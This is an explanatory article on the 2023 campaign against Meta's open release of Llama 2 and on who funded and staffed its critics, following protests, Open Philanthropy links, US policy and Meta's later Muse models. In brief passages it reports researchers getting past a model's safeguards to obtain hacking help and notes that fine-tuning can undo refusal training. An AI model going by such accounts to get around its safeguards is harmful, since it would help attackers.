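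The press was much more interested than Elmore had expected, and she told The Inside View that she almost could not handle the attention. She suspected that many journalists already had things to say about Meta and that the protest gave them a reason to say them. They asked her about other ways Meta had angered people. A protest outside a company's office also made a clearer story than one about what governments should do. Her second protest, in October, targeted an AI safety summit in Britain and got less attention than she had hoped. Elmore's account, like the senators' letter, suggests that Meta attracted criticism partly because so many people already distrusted it.

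### The coverage and the replies

Reporters also covered the case for open models. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, wrote that others considered an open approach "the only way to ensure trust", in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*. The same passage says that Meta had released Llama 2 "without any restrictions", which is wrong because the licence imposed some. DailyAI reported that defenders thought open models would spread the technology more widely and earn trust through transparency. Its writer compared Meta's releases to throwing "a live grenade" into the public, but also doubted that leaving AI to a few companies would be better.

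DailyAI also observed that open models threatened the way OpenAI and Microsoft made money, but it did not suggest that either company was behind the protest. *Responsible Use*, an article from the Washington think tank New America, quotes Mozilla's joint statement and likewise connects safety with involving a broader range of security experts and developers. This does not answer Elmore's main complaint, which was about recall.

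Neither Meta nor Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, appears to have replied to the protesters in public. The closest Meta came to a reply was Zuckerberg's statement to senators earlier that month that the company would think again if its systems came close to superintelligence. Elmore had attacked LeCun by name in the press release. She said he was not worried about bad actors getting powerful AI, even if it was smarter than people, because good people's AI would defeat theirs. She called this "a Wild West". How well such a defence would work depends on the attack. A good spam filter can stop a flood of machine-written messages in seconds, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine that AI helped to design.

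Elmore later said that people in open-source machine learning had been "pretty nasty". Someone on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly claiming that foreign companies could not build models as powerful as Meta's. She was astonished by how many people misunderstood what she had thought was a simple message, that Meta should not share its weights.

### Rob Miles's doubts

Elmore made those remarks in October in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a conversation that the LessWrong user jacobjacob arranged to discuss whether protests were a good idea. Miles had chosen "Careful Now" partly because he could not think of anything else that he would fully endorse and that would fit on a sign. He found AI policy so uncertain that it felt "almost dishonest" to shout for a measure when he saw at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse.

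Miles also worried that campaigning could distort campaigners' own thinking. He compared careful thinking about AI to making computer chips in a clean room, where a speck of dust can ruin the work, and politics to mud wrestling. A campaigner might phrase a claim to persuade people, forget having done so, and end up believing the distorted version. Elmore thought that people could switch between the two ways of talking. She argued that a slogan could be less specific than an essay and still be true, and that campaigning was not an easy temptation for her because her own community didn't want her to do it.

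Miles warned campaigners against mixing arguments. He thought that most AI was good and would stay good for a while, and that the real danger was a future system that pursued its own aims. If campaigners made three complaints at once, opponents could answer the weakest and appear to have won. The protest was open to this criticism because its press release cited current pornography and fraud alongside the future risk of biological weapons. Elmore was not sure that mixing arguments mattered, since people could have several good reasons to want the same policy.

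Miles ended the conversation no keener to protest, but he wanted somebody to do it, and he had begun to suspect that his community's distaste for activism was irrational. jacobjacob then asked what was holding people back. Elmore thought the main obstacle was that people in AI safety feared the labs would dislike the protests and their careers would suffer. Miles called this "straightforward cowardice". If Elmore was right, the labs did influence the circle that the protesters came from, as the network version of the capture charge says, but that influence kept people away from protests.

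### Protests against the closed labs

Activists had protested against closed labs before they protested against Meta. The main group was PauseAI, a volunteer movement founded in 2023 to demand a halt to the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI's list of past events starts with protests at Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May 2023, at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May and at Microsoft in Brussels on 23 May. The Meta protest came four months later, and PauseAI lists it as "not officially PauseAI". Anthropic does not appear on the list, which runs to February 2024.

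The demands in May would have hurt the closed labs more than Meta. In its press release for the Brussels protest, PauseAI (2023) argued that governments would have to impose a pause because AI companies were in a race to the bottom and would not risk their competitive position by stopping voluntarily. A pause on training more powerful models would mostly have restricted the companies about to train them, which in 2023 meant OpenAI, Google and Anthropic first. Meta could have kept publishing models like Llama 2.

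PauseAI's supporters also distrusted the labs' political influence. When they called protests in seven cities for 21 October, they complained that politicians were mostly meeting the chief executives of AI companies, who would push for policies that suited them. They were objecting to regulatory capture, though defenders of open weights might accuse them of assisting it.

This record is mainly PauseAI's, and Elmore's first target was Meta, but Elmore and PauseAI overlapped heavily. Elmore organised the October protest in San Francisco with PauseAI and later founded its American branch. One person who attended estimated that 30 to 40 people came, and that he already knew about 80% of them from the local circle of effective altruists, AI safety researchers and members of the related "rationalist" community.

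Many people in that circle worked for the labs or had friends who did, and Elmore disliked this. She told The Inside View that it was as if climate activists and oil executives "hung out together and dated and went to parties together". She thought OpenAI had "captured" people who cared about safety by hiring them, and that outsiders could not understand how anyone who believed AI was so dangerous could help build it. The charge of capture through personal networks fits her surroundings quite well but does not predict how she behaved.

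### The protest at OpenAI and the dispute over its accuracy

On 12 February 2024 Elmore led a protest outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. In January OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules for customers, and the press then reported that it was working with the Pentagon. The protesters demanded that OpenAI take no military clients. Elmore had planned to protest there before this news because OpenAI was the leading developer. She told employees who disliked the change that they could leave or agitate from within.

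A member of the Effective Altruism Forum accused the organisers of deceiving people. Elmore had at first said that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that sets out its mission, when it had changed only its usage policy. She corrected this before the protest. The more serious complaint was that she had not mentioned that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon's research agency on open-source cybersecurity tools, that it was discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans, and that its policy still banned using its services to develop weapons. The critic also argued that the old policy covered only OpenAI's public services and would not have prevented a separate military contract.

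The omission affected who came. According to the critic, three or four pro-Palestinian activists joined because they thought OpenAI's technology might be helping the Israeli military, and one of his housemates lost interest in attending after learning the details. Elmore replied that she had been too immersed in the subject to realise readers would assume the work involved weapons, and that she felt "chagrined" at having miscommunicated. She rejected the accusation that she had meant to deceive anyone. The critic had warned her in January that the message might mislead people. He later softened the title of his post.

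The message was misleading, whatever Elmore intended, and she had the missing facts in time to include them. During her interview with The Inside View, before the protest, another participant mentioned the cybersecurity tools and OpenAI's promise not to work on weapons. He argued that the change was still worrying, because OpenAI had shown it would move closer to military work without warning and might do so again. His argument was better than the one on the leaflets, and it did not depend on leaving out facts. The interviewer said he felt uncomfortable accusing a company without knowing what it was doing. Elmore asked whether protesters should have to wait for certainty when companies deliberately kept such things secret.

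Elmore's critics said she exaggerated in both protests, first about the danger of Llama 2 and then about the extent of OpenAI's military work. A campaigner trying to protect closed labs would have had no reason to exaggerate the case against OpenAI.

### London, 2025 and 2026

PauseAI continued to protest against closed labs. In June 2025 it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI lists this as its biggest protest up to then, though it drew only a few dozen people. In late February 2026 it joined a new British group, Pull the Plug, for a march from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta, DeepMind and Google. About 300 people were there at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day.

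By then Meta was one target among several, and the release of its model weights was no longer the main complaint against it. Outside its office, the leader of the march asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" each time. The marchers were a much broader group than Elmore's 25. Picture-book illustrators complained that AI companies had taken their work, and others talked about the water that data centres use. Few seemed to belong to a small circle with friends in the labs. Several marchers told Transformer's reporter that they had not been following that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

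### Elmore's support for action against Anthropic

In 2026 Elmore, by then the executive director of PauseAI US, spoke at another protest, Stop the AI Race, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. But she was moving away from protests at company offices, and she left San Francisco for Washington to focus on members of Congress and their constituents. That summer she also supported a government measure that did more immediate damage to a closed lab than any protest had.

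On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the latter a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gave only to trusted organisations. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending Fable for every customer, including Americans. The government reportedly acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to help with hacking. Anthropic disagreed with the order, and the Commerce Department lifted it less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the government's approach as volatile and says it undercuts safety.

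Elmore approved of the restriction. In Shapira's interview with her, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she admitted export controls were a strange way to regulate AI, but she was glad to see the government "calling their bluff". She argued that if Anthropic believed its models were as dangerous as it said, it should not release them. She was surprised that anyone who cared about safety took Anthropic's side. The only complaint she wanted to hear was that the government should treat OpenAI's Codex the same way. She said nobody could be serious about safety and work at Anthropic, and called one researcher who had joined it a "sellout".

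Liron Shapira, the host, largely shares Elmore's fears but disagreed with her about Fable. He thought it would help defenders of computer systems more than attackers, and that the world should keep the benefits of a gamble that had paid off. Elmore answered that a few quiet days after a release did not prove that it had. She also worried that if people allowed each small step because the real danger still lay ahead, they would never learn to stop. Shapira found this second point convincing, though it would justify withholding almost any new model, however useful.

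She was now applying to Anthropic a stricter version of the standard she had applied to Meta in 2023. Outside Meta, she had objected that published weights let people escape the safeguards a company can maintain on its own service. Now she argued that those safeguards were not good enough either, because people had found ways around them in every major release. Her position could still have helped a closed lab, since OpenAI might have picked up some of Anthropic's customers had the order lasted. But it is hard to see how any lab would have wanted her as an advocate, since she was asking the government to do the same to all of them.

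## Who funded and staffed the critics

No closed lab is known to have paid any of the 2023 critics, but some of the critics shared donors or colleagues with the labs. The critics' finances help to test the direction and network versions of the capture charge. Less than three months before she led the protest outside Meta, Holly Elmore was living on a gift from one supporter and looking for funding for the next six months.

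### Elmore's donors

In July 2023 Elmore asked for $85,000 on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. She wanted $50,000 for six months' salary in the San Francisco Bay Area, including about $10,000 for tax. The rest was for travel, events and supplies, plus a $15,000 buffer. A supporter, Greg Colbourn, had already given her enough for two months. She had applied elsewhere but had no other funders at that point.

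A closed lab would have had little reason to fund her proposals. She wanted to build a popular movement for a moratorium on the most advanced AI, and she complained that the labs had much easier access to politicians than campaigners did. She was also considering stunts, including suing the labs for building weapons of mass destruction.

Most of the money Elmore later described came from individuals. She wrote that she was able to leave her job because of gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from donors connected with Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away part of their income. She was not a registered charity, so these donors could not deduct the gifts from their taxes. She also received a grant from Lightspeed Grants, a programme that aimed to make decisions quickly.

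These donors came from effective altruism, as did Elmore, who had helped run its Harvard group from 2014 to 2020. Her funding partly fits the network version of the capture charge, because many people at the labs came from the same movement. But she had worked on wild animal welfare, not on AI, and in a comment on Manifund (2023) she described herself as "someone without attachments in the AI Safety space".

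Elmore thought this gave her a freedom that other people lacked. She needed nothing from the labs, so she could picket them without losing anything. She said several people had told her they were afraid to do things that AI companies disliked, because the companies might stop cooperating with their organisations or with ARC, a nonprofit that tested the labs' models. Nobody else can check her account of these private conversations, but if it is right, a list of donors would miss an important kind of influence. An organisation that tests unreleased models needs the labs' permission, even if it takes none of their money.

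### Why Open Philanthropy did not fund her

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, did not support Elmore. She says it would not fund her organisation "for political reasons". She has also alleged that it put her off because it wanted Anthropic to win.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have answered Elmore in public, and there are more ordinary explanations. It may have thought her plans were weak, or that protests would make AI safety look extreme. "Political reasons" could also mean that it did not want to pay for political campaigning. Elmore worried at first that her appeal involved too much advocacy even for Manifund, and she rewrote it to include only activities that a charity could legally fund. She also had no organisation in 2023, and she began to seek grants from foundations only after Manifund agreed to act as her charitable sponsor.

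The allegation also fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic's friends were behind the campaign against Meta. Even if Open Philanthropy wanted Anthropic to win, it declined to fund a campaigner whose first target was one of Anthropic's competitors. It may have foreseen that she would target Anthropic too, but its refusal is still poor evidence that it was using her against Meta.

### Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI, Anthropic and Facebook

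Elmore's suspicion had some basis, because Open Philanthropy had close ties to two of the closed labs. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. He is married to Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and became its president. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Open Philanthropy's work, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a newswire, adds that Sam Altman had led a funding round for Asana, a software company Moskovitz co-founded.

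OpenAI was purely a nonprofit in 2017, so Open Philanthropy gained influence from its grant but no shares. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, by contrast, gave him a personal stake in the company's success. He could gain if a rule against open weights removed some of the free models competing with Anthropic's, whether or not this affected his giving.

Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, now Meta, so some of the money behind Meta's critics came originally from Meta's own success. That makes it harder to describe them simply as people paid to oppose a rival, but Moskovitz's financial interests weaken this defense of Open Philanthropy. Meta earned its money from advertising, so a rule against giving models away would have done little harm to the value of any Meta shares he still held. Anthropic sold access to models, so free models threatened it more directly. If he had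 thought only about his own wealth, the investment in Anthropic would have given him more reason to care about open weights than his history at Facebook did.

These ties are good evidence of a conflict of interest but weak evidence of Open Philanthropy's motives. The organization gave away money on a large scale and said it was worried about the long-term effects of AI. A funder with that worry might both support safety-minded labs and oppose some open releases, but the same ties would exist if its motives were commercial.

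### PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute

PauseAI had even less money than Elmore at first. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023, and its members organised protests in their free time. PauseAI says it became a registered foundation in February 2024, five months after the protest at Meta.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, had inspired PauseAI's name.

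The Future of Life Institute says it takes no donations from large technology companies or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Its largest donor "by far" is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The institute says he has no role in its decisions. It says only one donor, the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, can influence its positions, because he has been on its board since it began.

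Tallinn has invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. The institute's ban on corporate donations does not cover a wealthy individual who owns part of a lab, so it allows the kind of connection expected under the network version of the charge. Open Philanthropy has also funded the institute. Four of the grants it lists, made from 2017 to 2020, total $626,000. The largest was $250,000, and the last came three years before the protest at Meta, so they are a minor link.

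Elmore's American branch, PauseAI US, is legally separate from the original group and had a more direct connection to Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances. In a public appeal in late 2024, PauseAI US (2024) said it had received several "speculation grants", which are small early payments, but nothing from the fund's main round. It had only enough money to last until the end of the year and wanted another $150,000 to continue until the middle of 2025. Its main expense was salaries, at $260,000 a year.

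In the discussion below the appeal, one commenter suggested that funders with money in AI companies might be reluctant to pay for work that slowed those companies down. Another thought Tallinn left grant decisions to other people because his investments created a conflict of interest. A third replied that he generally did not vote on the fund's grants, but doubted that the conflict was the reason. Nobody produced evidence that his investments had affected the decision on PauseAI US.

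The same appeal invited readers to a protest at Anthropic on 22 November, which suggests that Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, did not control PauseAI US. The largest gift to the group mentioned in that discussion was one bitcoin, worth $90,000, from an individual who complained that the big funders in AI safety were spending too little on campaigns for a pause.

None of the three people then on its staff had come from an AI lab. Elmore had been a biologist, Lee Green had been a consultant, and Felix De Simone had worked on environmental campaigns. De Simone had also organised an effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, so two of the three had led student effective altruism groups.

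Elmore wrote during a fundraising contest that PauseAI US had "no big funders", but at another time she named the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Both statements could be true if the grants were small. Her claim to be independent of the labs and of Open Philanthropy holds on the available evidence, but it would be too strong to say she is independent of everyone with a financial interest in a lab.

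### The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for Humane Technology

The two nonprofits that made the main arguments against Llama 2 had different backers. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the paper on open release, had close ties to Open Philanthropy, one of its largest funders. The two also shared people. Di Cooke, a former research fellow at the centre, was in the first class of Open Philanthropy's policy fellowship, which began its placements in 2022.

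Tristan Harris represented the Center for Humane Technology at the Senate forum. Its funders have included large foundations with a general interest in technology and society, such as the Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up. The center's quarrel with Facebook began long before LLaMA and explains its criticism of Meta's open-weight releases better than any tie to OpenAI or Anthropic does.

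Open Philanthropy's money also reached an organisation that later defended open models. Its list of its first 15 fellows places one, Michael Yang, at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which joined Mozilla in March 2024 in urging the US government to be cautious about restricting open weights. Yang had worked there on fairness in the government's use of technology, so the fellowship did not pay for that campaign. But a funder trying to unite organisations against open models would have chosen its fellows' hosts more carefully.

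### The fellow from OpenAI in Blumenthal's office

The closest personal link between a closed lab and the critics was in the Senate. In October 2023, Politico reported that a fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the investigation for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

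A congressional fellow works temporarily in an office while somebody else pays the salary, and a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people working in government this way. Blumenthal's fellow came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find posts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of its fellows earned $105,000 a year, far less than they could have earned at an AI company.

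Politico focused mainly on Open Philanthropy, which had provided much of the money. It counted more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded, including some in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who worked most closely with Chuck Schumer on AI. Lazzaro concluded that Silicon Valley was "trying to sway government officials quietly from the inside".

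The facts about Blumenthal's office do not fully support Lazzaro's conclusion. The fellow had worked for OpenAI, and a nonprofit with money from Open Philanthropy then paid the fellow's salary. These facts do not show what the fellow worked on or that the fellow was still acting for OpenAI. A continuing financial stake in OpenAI would have been a more serious conflict than a previous job, but Lazzaro does not mention one. Lazzaro also does not mention a Horizon fellow in the office of Josh Hawley, whose name is on both the letter to Meta and the licensing framework.

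### Whether the fellow arrived before the letter

The senators sent their letter to Meta on 6 June 2023, so the fellow could have influenced it only by starting before then. The available evidence suggests the fellow started later, but it is not conclusive.

The fellow almost certainly belonged to the programme's second class. Open Philanthropy lists a host for every member of the first class, which started in summer 2022, and none went to Blumenthal. Some fellows changed hosts for their second year, but this one came to Congress straight from OpenAI.

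According to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, congressional fellows in the second class would train in Washington for three weeks in either January or June 2023, spend about three weeks finding an office, and start work in February or July. A fellow who started in February would have had four months to work on the letter, while one who started in July would have arrived after it was sent.

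A July start looks more likely than a February one. On 22 August Horizon posted on Twitter that its 2023 fellows were starting work "this summer", in a post reproduced by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The post was about the whole class, so a few fellows could have started earlier. An unnamed partner organisation trained the congressional fellows, and it may have been TechCongress, an older programme that places technologists in Congress. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists ten fellows who took up posts after training in January 2023. None of them went to Blumenthal, so if TechCongress was the partner, a February start is unlikely.

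If the fellow started in July, they had no part in the letter but could have worked on the licensing framework, which the senators published in early September. Open Philanthropy's description of the job included drafting legislation and preparing for hearings. Blumenthal also came to favour a new agency around that time.

The timing is weak evidence that the former OpenAI employee influenced the senator. A new staff member would have had only a few weeks to change his mind. OpenAI did not need a former employee in the office to make its views known, since Altman had already recommended a licensing agency to the senator in May, in public and possibly in private. Yoshua Bengio and other academics also wanted strict rules.

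TechCongress says other fellows helped organise the Senate's AI hearing with Altman in May, though it does not name them. It also says its fellows managed the investigation into allegations by Frances Haugen, the whistleblower who gave Congress Facebook's internal research in 2021. Congress was short of technical staff, so it borrowed fellows for both its inquiries into Meta and its first efforts on AI. Borrowed staff can bring their former employers' assumptions with them, even if nobody sent them to lobby.

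### How independent Horizon was

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied that the funder controlled the fellows. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". He said Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy and worked in that role until they could set up their own organisation and pay fellows directly.

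Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, gave The Chronicle of Philanthropy a similar account. He said that he had run the project independently from the beginning, and that Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows worked on, and refused money from donors who wanted particular political results. Asked about fellows from large AI companies, he replied that some former employees were "quite critical based on what they've seen there". He had worked at OpenAI himself for a few months as a contractor.

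His point about former employees is reasonable, but only for individuals. People sometimes leave a company because they disagree with it, and someone who knows how OpenAI works may ask it harder questions than a career civil servant could. It does not follow that a programme is neutral, because the organisers can still choose people who share an outlook.

The programme's early documents suggest that applicants' outlook did matter. In its first announcement, Open Philanthropy said it hoped to expand the community working where US policy overlapped with its own "longtermism-motivated" work. Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the distant future matter a great deal morally. The organisers, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as Technology Policy Fellowship, wrote that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared the funder's focus on the long term.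 Horizon later said it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment. The organisers' and Horizon's statements describe different programmes, but both may have been accurate when made, since Horizon became a separate organisation after the first class.

Open Philanthropy also kept some formal power over the 2023 class. Under its published terms, fellows could extend their placements by agreement with their hosts and Open Philanthropy. Levine's statement covered how fellows entered the programme and where they went, but not renewals. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy used this power to influence anyone's work. Still, fellows who hoped for a second year would have known they might need its consent.

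Money was the stronger tie. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first class, or about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. The money covered salaries, training and other costs. Zwetsloot said Horizon always meant to have several funders, and by late 2023 it had others, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. But Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna make many of their gifts, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

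An organisation's staff may not share the views of its main funder. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views and some were sceptical of effective altruism.

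## What Congress and Meta did from 2024 to 2026

Congress did not enact the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023, and a 2024 government study advised against restricting open weights. Meta kept publishing its leading models until 2025, when it began to keep the best ones closed, but there is little evidence that the critics of 2023 contributed much to that change.

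### The Commerce Department's advice

The executive branch gave the government's most direct answer to the critics. One provision of the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 required the Commerce Department to study powerful models with public weights and recommend a policy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the task and asked for public comments in February 2024. It received 332, according to its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. OpenAI submitted one of them.

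The agency compared three policies. The government could restrict the publication of weights, keep evaluating the models and prepare to respond, or accept and promote openness. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* favours the second and concludes that the government should not restrict weights for the time being. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024), which announced this on 30 July 2024, also praised open-weight models for bringing AI tools to small companies, researchers and nonprofits.

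NTIA thought the evidence was too thin to declare open weights safe, partly because "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It also admitted that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models. The Centre for the Governance of AI and Holly Elmore were most worried about those models, so NTIA left their main claim unanswered.

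The Centre and NTIA mainly disagreed about what to do in the meantime. The Centre's paper had called it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could cause extreme harm, while NTIA wanted to gather evidence first. The weakness of waiting is that a published model can't be recalled if the evidence later shows it is dangerous.

### The senators' bill of 2025

Blumenthal and Hawley followed their framework, which had been only an outline, with a bill on 29 September 2025. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI systems. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation, the programme would have to begin within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

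Accounts of the bill differ on how closely it resembles licensing. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, emphasises transparency and says developers would submit information about their products to the department before deploying them. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a stronger requirement, under which a company could not offer an advanced model to consumers across state or national borders until the model met safety criteria. If Nextgov's account is right, the senators had kept the main feature of licensing, though they no longer called it that.

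The bill covers closed labs as well as open-weight developers. Participation would be mandatory for any developer whose systems cross a set computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such a threshold depends on how a company trains a model, not on how it releases it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train some of the largest models, so they would be among the first companies the programme tested. A university group with a modest budget would probably fall below the threshold. This is better for small open-source developers than the framework, which left their position unclear.

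As under the framework, equal coverage could still place a heavier burden on open-weight developers than on closed labs. A closed lab that broke the rules could stop the daily fines by switching its model off. If Meta deleted a download page, copies would keep circulating, and officials would have to decide whether that counted as a continuing violation. Evaluators would also find it harder to approve open weights if they considered what people could do with a model after fine-tuning it.

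Some people who fear advanced AI wherever it is built supported the bill. An article on a site run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, calls it "an exciting step" towards preventing catastrophe, with only a handful of small flaws (MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025)). The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on the day the senators introduced it, and by June 2026 Legisletter showed no further action.

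### Meta's releases up to Llama 4

Meta spent the two years after the protest releasing larger models. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote an essay arguing that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and make it possible to deploy AI more safely. TIME contrasted the essay with warnings from AI safety researchers, who said that open models had already led to harms such as deepfakes and could lead to much worse. Zuckerberg argued that most of these concerns were unfounded. TIME also reported that Meta's strategy had put financial pressure on its competitors, as the effect version of the capture charge assumes.

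Meta published Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The model has 400 billion weights, nearly six times as many as the largest Llama 2. It was Meta's most capable model at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026). Its release showed no sign that the senators, Tristan Harris or Elmore had frightened the company.

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which named cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as dangers that could stop a release. The senators had asked in 2023 whether Meta had a rule for when a model was too capable to publish. But Meta and 15 other AI companies had promised frameworks of this kind at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that promise is a likelier reason for Meta's framework than the senators' question. The framework did not prevent the release of Llama 4 in April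 2025.

Zuckerberg sounded warier in July 2025. He wrote in a short statement that "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. He had expressed similar caution before. According to Fortune (2025), he said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish. He had told senators much the same in September 2023.

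### The closed Muse Spark

By the summer of 2025 Meta was also reorganising its AI work. Alexandr Wang joined that year as part of a nearly $15 billion deal with his company, Scale AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to open-source parts of its new AI models*. He took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In December Bloomberg reported that Meta planned to keep its future language models closed.

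The division's first model was Muse Spark, which could work with images as well as text, use software tools and coordinate several AI agents. Meta announced it on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark* but did not publish the weights. The same day, it published a separate post about testing, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta still planned to release open versions of its new models eventually, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure that the open versions did not create new levels of risk. The Decoder added that the largest models would stay closed. This policy differed from the one Elmore had protested against, under which Meta published its strongest model.

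### The partial return to open weights

On 10 August 2026, near the end of a 6,500-word essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". The essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, argues that the greatest danger is a few people, companies or governments controlling superintelligence. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discussed. Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer, on the same day as the essay. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) calls its licence permissive.

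Several passages in the essay answer arguments from 2023, though Zuckerberg names none of the people who made them. He repeats his claim that open-source systems are more secure, which the Centre for the Governance of AI had accepted for ordinary software but doubted for AI. On biological weapons, he writes that there is little history to go on, that governments would find it easier to control physical materials than knowledge, and that Meta should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". That rule is sensible for a model on Meta's own computers, but for published weights it is open to Elmore's objection that nobody can recall them.

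Zuckerberg also gave up some control over releases, at least on paper. Meta's independent board of directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him to be the "sole decision-maker". This would probably not satisfy Harris, who had complained in 2023 that Meta had decided for the whole world what was safe, because the board is still part of Meta. In a reply quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that Meta had chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to arrange a pause. He objected to building superintelligence at all, a much broader complaint than the one about releasing weights.

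Meta's policy became clearer in October. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models, and offered access through its own API (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). At first it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, 2026). On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an older and weaker model. Wang then said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Bloomberg, cited in Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

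As of late 2026, Meta publishes good models and sells access to its best ones. This is close to the position Sam Altman took in September 2023.

### What Meta now does before it publishes

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Meta trained it further to refuse harmful requests because people would run it without a hosted model's filters. Meta also tested the model against its current safety framework, a successor to the one from 2025, and reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it met the thresholds for release. This is an improvement on the release of LLaMA. As with Llama 2, however, users can undo the extra training by fine-tuning the model, and the announcement recommends a tool for fine-tuning.

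The licence is stricter than Llama 2's in most respects. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, describes its terms in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). A company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta. This requirement covers far more companies than Llama 2's limit on monthly users did. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must agree to avoid a list of forbidden uses.

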